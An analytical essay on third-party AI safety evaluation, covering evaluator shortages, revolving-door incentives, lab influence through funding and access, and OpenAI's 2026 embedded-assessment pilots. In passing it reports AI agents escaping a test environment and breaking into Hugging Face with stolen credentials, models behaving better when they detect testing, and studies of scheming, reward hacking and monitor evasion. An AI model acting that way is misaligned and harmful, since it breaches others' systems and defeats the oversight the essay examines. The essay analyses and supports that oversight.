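Pay is less of an obstacle than the figures for the top 1 per cent suggest. METR's March 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and Apollo Research's for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* offered £100,000 to £200,000 (about $135,000 to $270,000). In the Census data, male AI researchers in industry earned an average of $158,000 between 2011 and 2021, and women $113,000, in 2015 dollars. Even after adjusting for inflation, METR's lowest salary is above both averages.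 METR can therefore outbid an ordinary technology company for an ordinary AI researcher, but not a lab that badly wants a particular person, and someone who has just tested several of the most advanced models is quite likely to be such a person.

In its first year, Apollo lost some candidates to industry because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. By December 2024 it reported that every first-choice candidate had accepted its offer, though it still described its salaries as uncompetitive. It had kept an average of nine months' spending in reserve that year, and its leaders complained that raising money took them away from technical work and management. Higher salaries would have helped it hire, and so would funding that arrived early enough to make firm offers.

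Universities may have a similar problem. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that American computer science departments had too few teachers to meet demand. Yet Inside Higher Ed reported that universities generally succeed when they try to hire AI faculty, and that the number of new PhDs who wanted academic careers had grown faster than the number of posts. The labs have since raised their pay, so universities may now find it harder to fill posts. But if the main shortage was of posts, a university that wanted more people to test AI systems could have hired them by funding more posts.

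### Which shortage comes first

Evaluators need colleagues, computing power, access to a model and time with it, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A hypothetical organisation with twelve evaluators could complete six full assessments a year if each took two person-years, as Apollo's pilot did. It would complete only two if the labs gave it access just twice a year.

Now suppose a lab hires eight of the twelve. The remaining four can still complete two assessments a year, so the loss can go unnoticed while access is scarce. If the labs then allowed five assessments, all twelve could have done five, but the remaining four could still do only two.

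Short testing periods worsen the shortage of evaluators, and recruitment cannot fix this. To fit the 24 person-months of Apollo's pilot into two weeks before a release, an organisation would need about 52 evaluators, nearly twice Apollo's whole technical staff. They would also have to share what they learned almost instantly. In practice, an organisation with two weeks runs a few tests prepared in advance.

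More time alone may not be enough either. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may be unable to distinguish a safe model from one that has recognised the test. Adding more evaluators with the same access would not solve this problem.

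Computing costs matter most for the independent testing of released models, which needs no permission. These costs rise as models take on longer tasks. If an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks five times at $20 a run, the test costs $10,000. With longer tasks that cost $400 a run, it costs $200,000. Measuring how long skilled people take to do the same tasks is an additional expense. If three people each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, that task alone costs $12,000.

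The labs often cover the cost of running the models, as they do for METR, so computing limits evaluators less than its price suggests. This holds only while the labs keep covering that cost. An organisation that had to pay list prices would have to choose between running tests and hiring people to design them.

For unreleased models, the first limit on evaluators seems to be access, because staff and money are useless without it. For released models, the limit is more likely to be a shortage of experienced people, or of money to employ them and run long tests. The 2026 pilots inside OpenAI may be shifting the limit for unreleased models towards staff and money too, since deeper access takes more of each evaluator's time. Apollo already says of its monitoring work, in *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, that the "main blocker is having more hands on deck". If the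 four outside organisations that OpenAI has named each sent six people for four months, OpenAI would occupy 24 evaluators for that time, leaving fewer to test other labs' models.

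## Does the prospect of a job at a lab change what evaluators report?

Evaluators who work with a lab for months, as six of Apollo's did with OpenAI, get to know people who could later offer them jobs. If that prospect makes them go easy on the lab, the number of evaluators outside the labs overstates how much independent evaluation they do. But it might also make them more thorough, because a lab has little reason to hire an evaluator who misses things. Economists have looked for both effects among other people who often go to work for the companies they oversee, including credit-rating analysts, patent examiners, government lawyers, bank regulators and auditors.

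### Favours or skill

The quid pro quo hypothesis is that overseers go easy on companies that may hire them. As Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) point out in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, even without a bargain, an overseer may avoid annoying someone whom they will soon ask for a favour. The human capital hypothesis is that companies hire overseers for their expertise, so overseers who hope for such a job have a reason to learn more and to demonstrate their expertise through rigorous work.

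It is hard to tell from the hiring alone which hypothesis is right. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to their industry, on the day they announced they were hiring a former regulator. Investors evidently valued these hires, but they may have expected either lenient treatment or good advice.

Suppose an evaluator has found something that would embarrass a lab, and can either publish it or leave it out of the report. If they consider only their own interests, they will publish when

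V > d × W

V is what publishing is worth to an evaluator, in professional credit and a clear conscience. W is how much more a job at the lab would be worth to them than the career they would otherwise have, and d is how far publishing would reduce their chance of getting that job.

For illustration, suppose W is $1 million over several years, V is $50,000, and publishing would cut the evaluator's chance of a job from 10 to 6 per cent. The expected cost of publishing is 0.04 × $1 million, or $40,000, which is less than V, so they publish. If W were $1.5 million, the expected cost would be $60,000 and they would keep quiet, even though they would probably never work at the lab and nobody there had offered or threatened anything.

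If the lab hires for skill, a well-supported finding may improve the evaluator's chances. In that case d is negative, and they publish even if V is close to zero. A larger W gives them more reason to publish. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) uses the same multiplication in a model of credit analysts. The analysts put in effort until the burden of a little more equals the resulting rise in their chance of a better job, multiplied by what that job is worth. High pay at the labs therefore strengthens the effect of the job prospect on evaluators, but doesn't determine whether that effect favors publishing or withholding.

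The calculation changes when a lab might hire a whole team. Suppose six colleagues made the finding together, and the lab would hire all of them or none. Of the $50,000 that publishing is worth to someone working alone, suppose $20,000 comes from satisfying their conscience and $30,000 from professional credit. The six may have to split the credit, which would leave each with $5,000 of it, plus the full $20,000 for conscience. Publishing would then be worth $25,000 to each and still cost each $40,000, so all six would prefer silence, although any of them would have published the same finding alone. If satisfying their conscience were worth $60,000 to one of the six, that person would still want to publish, but would know that it left each of the other five $15,000 worse off.

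A team is also harder to silence than one person, because any member can object. This protects the finding only if an objection can reach people outside the team. If a director has final say over the report and a confidentiality agreement binds everyone else, the outcome depends on the interests of one person, who may well gain the most from a deal.

### Analysts who rate their future employers

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave for companies they have rated. Since a company may deserve a high rating it receives just before such a move, *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect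 as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

Kempf (2019), summarising the final version of *The Job Rating Game*, reports mostly the opposite. The study covers 245 analysts at the agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages) issued between 2000 and 2009. Of the analysts, 27 per cent later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated, though only 13 per cent joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured each analyst's errors using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at such a bank, an increase of 78 per cent.

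The banks may simply have hired the ablest analysts, who would have been accurate anyway. To find out whether the prospect of a job made analysts work harder, Kempf compared each analyst's ratings when bank jobs were easier and harder to get. One test used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and another used departures by analysts who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. Kempf estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. The effect may be so large partly because rating agencies offered little performance pay, which made a bank job the main reward for being right.

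Analysts still did favours when they rated a particular bank's deals. Optimism about one bank's deal made a job at that bank more likely, although general optimism did nothing for an analyst's career. There is similar evidence on stock analysts, who forecast companies' profits. In a study that Hedge Fund Alpha reposted, bias led to better careers only when it was towards potential employers. Kempf also cites work by Lourie, who found that analysts became more optimistic about a company that later hired them and more pessimistic about other companies. An evaluator who hoped to join one lab might likewise overrate that lab's models and underrate its competitors' models in a published comparison.

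### Patent examiners

At the US Patent and Trademark Office, examiners decide whether to grant patents, and supervisors mostly approve their decisions without much scrutiny. Many examiners later join law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to official lists of patent practitioners to see which examiners had joined which firms. The office allocates applications within each technical unit roughly at random, so examiners could not pick strong applications from firms they liked.

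Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. They also favoured firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to find work. Their leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years, as we would expect if they were thinking about job openings. Examiners who eventually left the patent office also favoured firms near their old universities, but those who stayed did not. The patents examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality.

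Because so many checks support the same conclusion, a shared taste in technology or a run of good applications is unlikely to explain the leniency. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them, so a study limited to actual moves would have missed part of the effect. If AI evaluators behave similarly, someone who never joins a lab may still have softened reports about several labs.

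The examiners who left were generally competent. Excluding patents granted to future and possible employers, the patents they approved drew 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' did. They resemble Kempf's analysts, who were better than average overall but tended to favour particular banks.

### Lawyers and bank regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets, and its lawyers often leave for firms that defend the companies it prosecutes. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) studied 336 SEC trial lawyers in 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher while at the agency. An increase in this specialisation from the median to the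 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

However, some outcomes were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or went to firms with many former SEC staff. The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files charges. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". DeHaan and colleagues could check for leniency at that earlier stage only indirectly. They reasoned that lawyers have less freedom to drop a case that the press is watching, so any leniency in such cases would have to show up later, in the charges, but they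 found no sign of it there.

Newer work on federal prosecutors contradicts the SEC result. Miller and Curry (2026) linked prosecutors' careers to the outcomes of their white-collar cases. Prosecutors who later left for private practice were more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed, most clearly in cases involving big law firms. SEC lawyers and federal prosecutors had similar job prospects, so profession alone does not determine which hypothesis holds.

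*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and more people joined the regulators as well. If leniency won people jobs, fewer should have left at such times. The economists attribute the pattern to what they call regulatory schooling, in which strict and complicated rules raise the market value of people who understand them. They warn against treating the result as conclusive in *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015). They measured enforcement by state and year and did not link it to individuals, so the totals could hide some regulators who did trade leniency for jobs.

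Regulatory schooling would have its own drawback, because it gives overseers a reason to prefer complexity. An AI evaluator might favour tests so complex that labs had to hire someone who understood them.

Some officials will give up pay to protect their job prospects. US federal employees face restrictions on their next job once their salary passes a certain level. Using payroll data on 22 million of them, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that an unusual number earned just below that level. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014, according to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), which is strong evidence that they were responding to the rule. The effect on their work looks smaller. The same economists estimate that removing all such restrictions would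 increase leniency by almost 3 per cent, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*.

### Auditors, and the colleagues who stay behind

Companies often hire finance executives from the firm that audits their accounts. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) compared companies that had done so with three control groups, looking for unusual accruals. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs before any cash moves, and managers can use them to make profits look better. Unusual accruals were no larger just before or just after the hire than in the control groups, so the auditors do not seem to have been more lenient with their future employers.

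Other studies measured what happened after the move. *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger abnormal accruals at companies that employed a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director. *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had worked for the audit firm were more likely to receive clean audit opinions. These results are weak evidence on whether the prospect of a job influences auditors, but they suggest that auditors may trust former colleagues too much. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes an experiment that supports this. Auditors were more likely to agree with a client's position if the client was a former partner of their firm, apparently in part because they found such a person more credible.

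When a lab hires most of an evaluation team, the few who remain may soon be reviewing safety claims that their former colleagues wrote. They may check those claims less closely because they know those colleagues are careful. Even an evaluator who doesn't want to join the lab could make this mistake.

### Why the results differ

Kempf suggests that it matters whether a study matches overseers with the particular employers who hired them. Studies that make this match tend to find that overseers favoured those employers, as with the corporate credit analysts and the patent examiners. Studies of everyone who leaves for industry tend to find better or tougher work, as at the SEC and among bank regulators. An overseer can gain a general reputation for rigour and still make an exception for one company. Some studies don't fit this pattern. Miller and Curry found leniency among prosecutors who left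 for private practice in general, and Geiger and colleagues found none even though they matched auditors with their own clients.

It also matters whether errors are discovered. Kempf could check the analysts' accuracy against the losses that investors eventually suffered, and a bank could in principle do the same before making an offer. A wrongly granted patent may never attract attention, because few patents go to court and most of those disputes settle. Where nobody can see the errors, an employer cannot reward accuracy and an overseer can do favours at little risk.

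Finally, overseers can do favours only if they have some discretion. Patent examiners have a great deal, and their names appear on the cover sheet of each decision they send to a law firm, so the firm knows who did it a favour. DeHaan and colleagues had to assume that SEC trial lawyers could affect the outcome of their cases, because otherwise tough outcomes would be little evidence of the lawyers' motives. Among federal employees, those who kept their pay below the threshold were concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers, where a company would have most to gain from an official's goodwill. Another study, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), concludes that restrictions should vary with the agency people leave and the role they take up.

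### How far this applies to AI evaluators

None of these studies observed people who test AI systems. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog, has traced more than 100 former senior staff of the Biden administration to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The count doesn't indicate that most of them ever tested a model, and it doesn't cover how they behaved in office. Any conclusion about evaluators therefore depends on how closely their situation resembles those of the other professions.

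The most important difference is that evaluators of frontier systems have only a few labs they could move to. The analysts Kempf studied were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating as one whose products they were rating. But METR's staff deal directly with most of the labs that might hire them, and researchers have most often found favours to prospective employers in that situation.

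When there are few employers, it also matters whether a finding concerns one lab or all of them. Using the earlier figures, suppose a damaging report on one lab lowers the evaluator's chance of a job there by 4 percentage points but raises it by 1 point at each of four competitors. The evaluator then loses nothing by publishing. Now suppose the finding is that all five labs keep poor records of how they use their own models. That could reduce the evaluator's chances by 4 points at each lab, or 20 points in total, a loss worth $200,000. Evaluators who want a job at any lab would then be most tempted to soften criticism of practices that all the labs share, and comparing how they treat different labs would not reveal this softening.

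The money at stake is also greater for AI evaluators. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that a patent examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Examiners facing a gap of that size were noticeably lenient, and the gap between nonprofit and lab pay can be many times larger. New laws may widen this gap. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms appoint 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators when the rules that apply to them tighten by one standard deviation, so labs may well want more evaluators once laws like California's take effect. On the other hand, many nonprofit evaluators could probably already earn more at a lab, so they are likely to value publishing more than a typical patent examiner values refusing a patent.

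Some types of test are easier for others to check than others. If an evaluator reports that a released model's safety filters are strong, users may prove otherwise within days. A report that a model showed no sign of scheming is much harder to check, particularly if the model never leaves the lab. The evaluator also decides how long to look. Someone who stops after two weeks can truthfully report having found nothing, even if they would have found something in a third week. Smallberg made a similar point about the SEC, where the important decisions may come before there is any public record.

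When a team is small, a lab can easily learn who was responsible for a finding. That helps the lab avoid troublesome people but also identify talented ones, and labs have good reason to want staff who find faults before users do. Meta hired three of Virtue AI's founders after they had co-written a benchmark that tested OpenAI's models with hostile instructions. Harsh testing evidently did not deter Meta, though the models belonged to a competitor.

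The most likely pattern among AI evaluators is the mixed one that Kempf found, as did Tabakovic and Wollmann. Evaluators who hope for a job at a lab probably work harder because of it, but on questions of judgement they are probably more lenient towards the labs they hope to join. The risk from this leniency is greatest where a single organisation assesses an unreleased model and nobody else can repeat the work.

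Researchers could test this directly using Cornaggia and colleagues' method. When several organisations assess the same model, as Apollo and two government institutes did with OpenAI's o1, researchers could compare the report of an evaluator who later joins OpenAI with the other reports. But they would need many such overlaps and many evaluators who moved to labs, and the field is probably too small to supply them.

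## How else can a lab influence the people who evaluate it?

A lab can influence evaluators without hiring them or raising the prospect of a job. It can fund their work and decide which of them get access to its unreleased models, and its staff can belong to the same small professional and social circles. The stronger these influences on outside evaluators already are, the less independence an acquisition can take away.

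### Who pays the evaluator

The clearest evidence on payment comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator. Of 473 factories, 240 kept the old arrangement. The other 233 each got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

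Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, and their readings clustered just below it. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report wrongly that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the difference. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest cut it most.

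The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the checking and the rewards all at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. An AI lab that pays its evaluators regardless of what they find has made only part of the change, because it still chooses them. Checking is also harder in AI. An engineer with the right instruments could repeat a reading at a factory chimney, but nobody can repeat a test of an unreleased model unless the lab agrees.

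Funding can bias results even when nobody falsifies anything. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than others to find that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

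The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality, such as how the researchers allocated patients to treatments. They did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks don't detect whatever produces the difference. A company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. It might also mostly sponsor studies of drugs it has good reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference would not be due to bias.

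A lab could also influence evaluations by choosing which ones to fund. If it expected its model to do well on tests of biological weapons risk and badly on tests of deception, it could fund only the first kind. Every report would be accurate, but readers would get too favorable a picture of the model unless they noticed which reports were missing.

Good evidence shows that companies fund academic AI researchers, but there is much less evidence about how the money affects research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla searched the CVs and web pages of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from large technology companies. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could determine had received some. The title refers to the tobacco industry's funding of friendly scientists, and they argue that technology companies likewise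 use grants to improve their image, steer research questions and find sympathetic academics.

Their count shows that anyone who wants a panel of prominent AI academics without financial ties to the industry will have few people to choose from. It doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because it doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, the comparison that makes the Cochrane review persuasive. A company might also fund professors who already agree with it, or fund the best-known ones regardless of their opinions. And four leading universities don't represent the rest.

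### Access as leverage

METR refuses the labs' money but uses free access to their models, and access may well be the stronger influence. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' July 2026 article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies voluntarily let outsiders test their private models, "you have to stay on their good side."

When access is voluntary, an evaluator may soften a report for fear that the lab will not invite them back. The previous section described the same calculation about a future job, but here the whole organisation bears the loss, including colleagues who had no part in the report. A lab can also change the public record without changing anyone's behaviour, by choosing whom to invite. Suppose four equally competent groups test a lab's models, two of them publish harsh reports, and the lab invites only the other two the following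 year. The next year's reports will probably be milder even though all the reports are honest and nobody has lowered their standards, so anyone looking for evaluators who had gone easy on the lab would find none.

Refusing access is much cheaper for a lab than hiring a team, since the lab doesn't have to pay salaries or compensate investors. But it achieves less, because the excluded group can still test the lab's released products and its competitors' unreleased ones. The group can also tell journalists that it was refused access, which would be awkward for a lab that has promised lawmakers outside scrutiny.

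Chan described an incentive but gave no example of an evaluator who had softened a finding. The working conditions Axios describes are consistent with that incentive, since evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill are in a weak position to demand better ones. Some testers said they now got days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limits, so they couldn't run large tests before release.

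Chan attributes the short testing periods, the limited connections and the expense of benchmarks largely to this dependence. That explanation seems plausible for the first two, though competition between labs to release models would shorten testing even if evaluators had a right to test. It is less convincing for the expense, because some of it comes from prices that labs don't set. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

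Labs can also influence which questions evaluators ask and when they publish their findings. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The list of areas is useful to evaluators, but it also gives those who hope to work with OpenAI a reason to propose projects that fit it. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers usually allow this, and it protects users when the problem is a flaw that others could exploit. When a finding is about how a lab manages its own risks, a delay protects the lab more than anyone else.

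### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to look for information they needed for a task. External testing just before a model's release could not have caught this, because it happened during development. Apollo Research argued in September that evaluators therefore needed the same access as employees. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

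OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented them as fulfilling commitments it had made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

Apollo Research's four-month pilot is the largest project with a published size. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align or control them. They will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of changes to the training, monitoring systems, and the researchers who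 could explain them.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors again.

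Transluce's staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They may also use some of their own tools.

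Goodfire, which turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI, will analyse the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be valuable, but it isn't outside scrutiny in the same sense as the other three projects.

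#### What the evaluators negotiated

The agreements give OpenAI considerable control over what becomes public, but the evaluators won some protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. Transluce also limited OpenAI's power to approve its staff to matters of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

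Apollo's rules on conversations are stricter. It may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo cannot see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and say how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitoring system may have been off. The rule does have a legitimate purpose, since an engineer can be wrong.

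Apollo's staff can also talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This makes it hard to raise a concern discreetly for a worried employee, who might be the only person who knows where to look.

#### What critics said, and Apollo's complaint

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made much the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could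 ask to speak to other employees.

Even some of the evaluators agree that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible evaluators, but should also be clear that it has not kept the promise. That is a fair judgement, since outsiders will see training records and internal tests that very few of them had seen before, and will publish at least part of what they find.

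A dispute at the start of December showed how much the agreements let OpenAI decide. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that the company had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Its announcement had referred to "selected" models and checkpoints, in the plural, but had not said how many. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

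Apollo complained publicly while its staff still depended on OpenAI for access. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that evaluators who depend on a lab for access won't criticize it publicly. Apollo had also insisted beforehand on the right to describe the limits of its work. Transluce intends to carry out a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, with broader access. It may soon face a harder choice than Apollo did, because it will be writing its first report while both it and OpenAI know that the terms of the second are still open.

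### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will explain things to them, and OpenAI has fired an employee who had done this. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently.

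The three employees OpenAI dismissed published a joint letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts of their firings, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, and that it was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

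OpenAI disputes this. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

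The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and they have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as victims of retaliation. They also report different reasons for their dismissals. Wang's has nothing to do with METR, so even if Korbak's account is accurate, it would be wrong to describe all three dismissals as punishment for talking to an evaluator. The three also deny telling The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, the subject of an article it published on 1 September.

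OpenAI's motive for the firing may matter less to outside evaluation than what its remaining employees believe. An employee who has seen the company fire METR's main contact, and doesn't know which rule that person broke, has reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow, even if OpenAI had good grounds. The letter claims that employees have become afraid to speak up, but its only witnesses are the three people who wrote it, and no current employee has publicly confirmed the claim.

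The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did sign a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later. The fear about access looks better founded, at least compared with Altman's promise. Korbak wrote after the November announcement that "employee-like access" had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Any retreat from the promise may be unrelated to the dismissals, since OpenAI could have found the promise impractical for other reasons, such as security.

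### Shared circles

Some influence needs neither money nor access. In a 2014 essay, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak tried to explain why American regulators had trusted the banks so much before 2008. He describes cultural capture as a process in which overseers come to share an industry's way of seeing things without being rewarded for it. Overseers are more likely to accept a view if it comes from people they consider part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know personally.

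AI evaluators are exposed to all of these. Many of them trained alongside people who now work at labs, go to the same conferences and read the same research. A lab's scientists have often seen more capable models than anyone outside, which gives them status and makes them hard to argue with. When such a scientist explains over dinner why a monitoring system is good enough, an evaluator may later check it less carefully. But the scientist may be right, and an evaluator persuaded by friendship will write the same report as one persuaded by the evidence, so cultural capture is very hard to prove in any single case.

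METR became the subject of an argument about such ties in September 2026. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics also objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies.

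METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. If so, the investigator's spouse was not yet on the company's foundation board during the investigation. But METR's answer does not address the kind of influence Kwak describes, which works without payments or official positions. Disclosing close personal relationships in the report itself would help more, because readers could then take them into account.

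The objections to METR also imply opposite biases. Friendship with people at the labs might make evaluators too trusting, while ties to effective altruism might make them too alarmed, since many in that movement consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. An evaluator could have both biases, and might be severe about the chance that a model escapes human control but hardly check how often it writes insecure software. If sharing a social circle does distort evaluation, it may do so mostly through what nobody thinks to test, and adding another evaluator from the same circle would not correct that.

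### When the evaluator contradicts the lab

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence that evaluators sometimes resist these pressures. METR depended on Anthropic's permission to see internal data, had recently recruited an Anthropic employee, and employed people Anthropic might well want to hire. It still published two documents about the company in November 2026.

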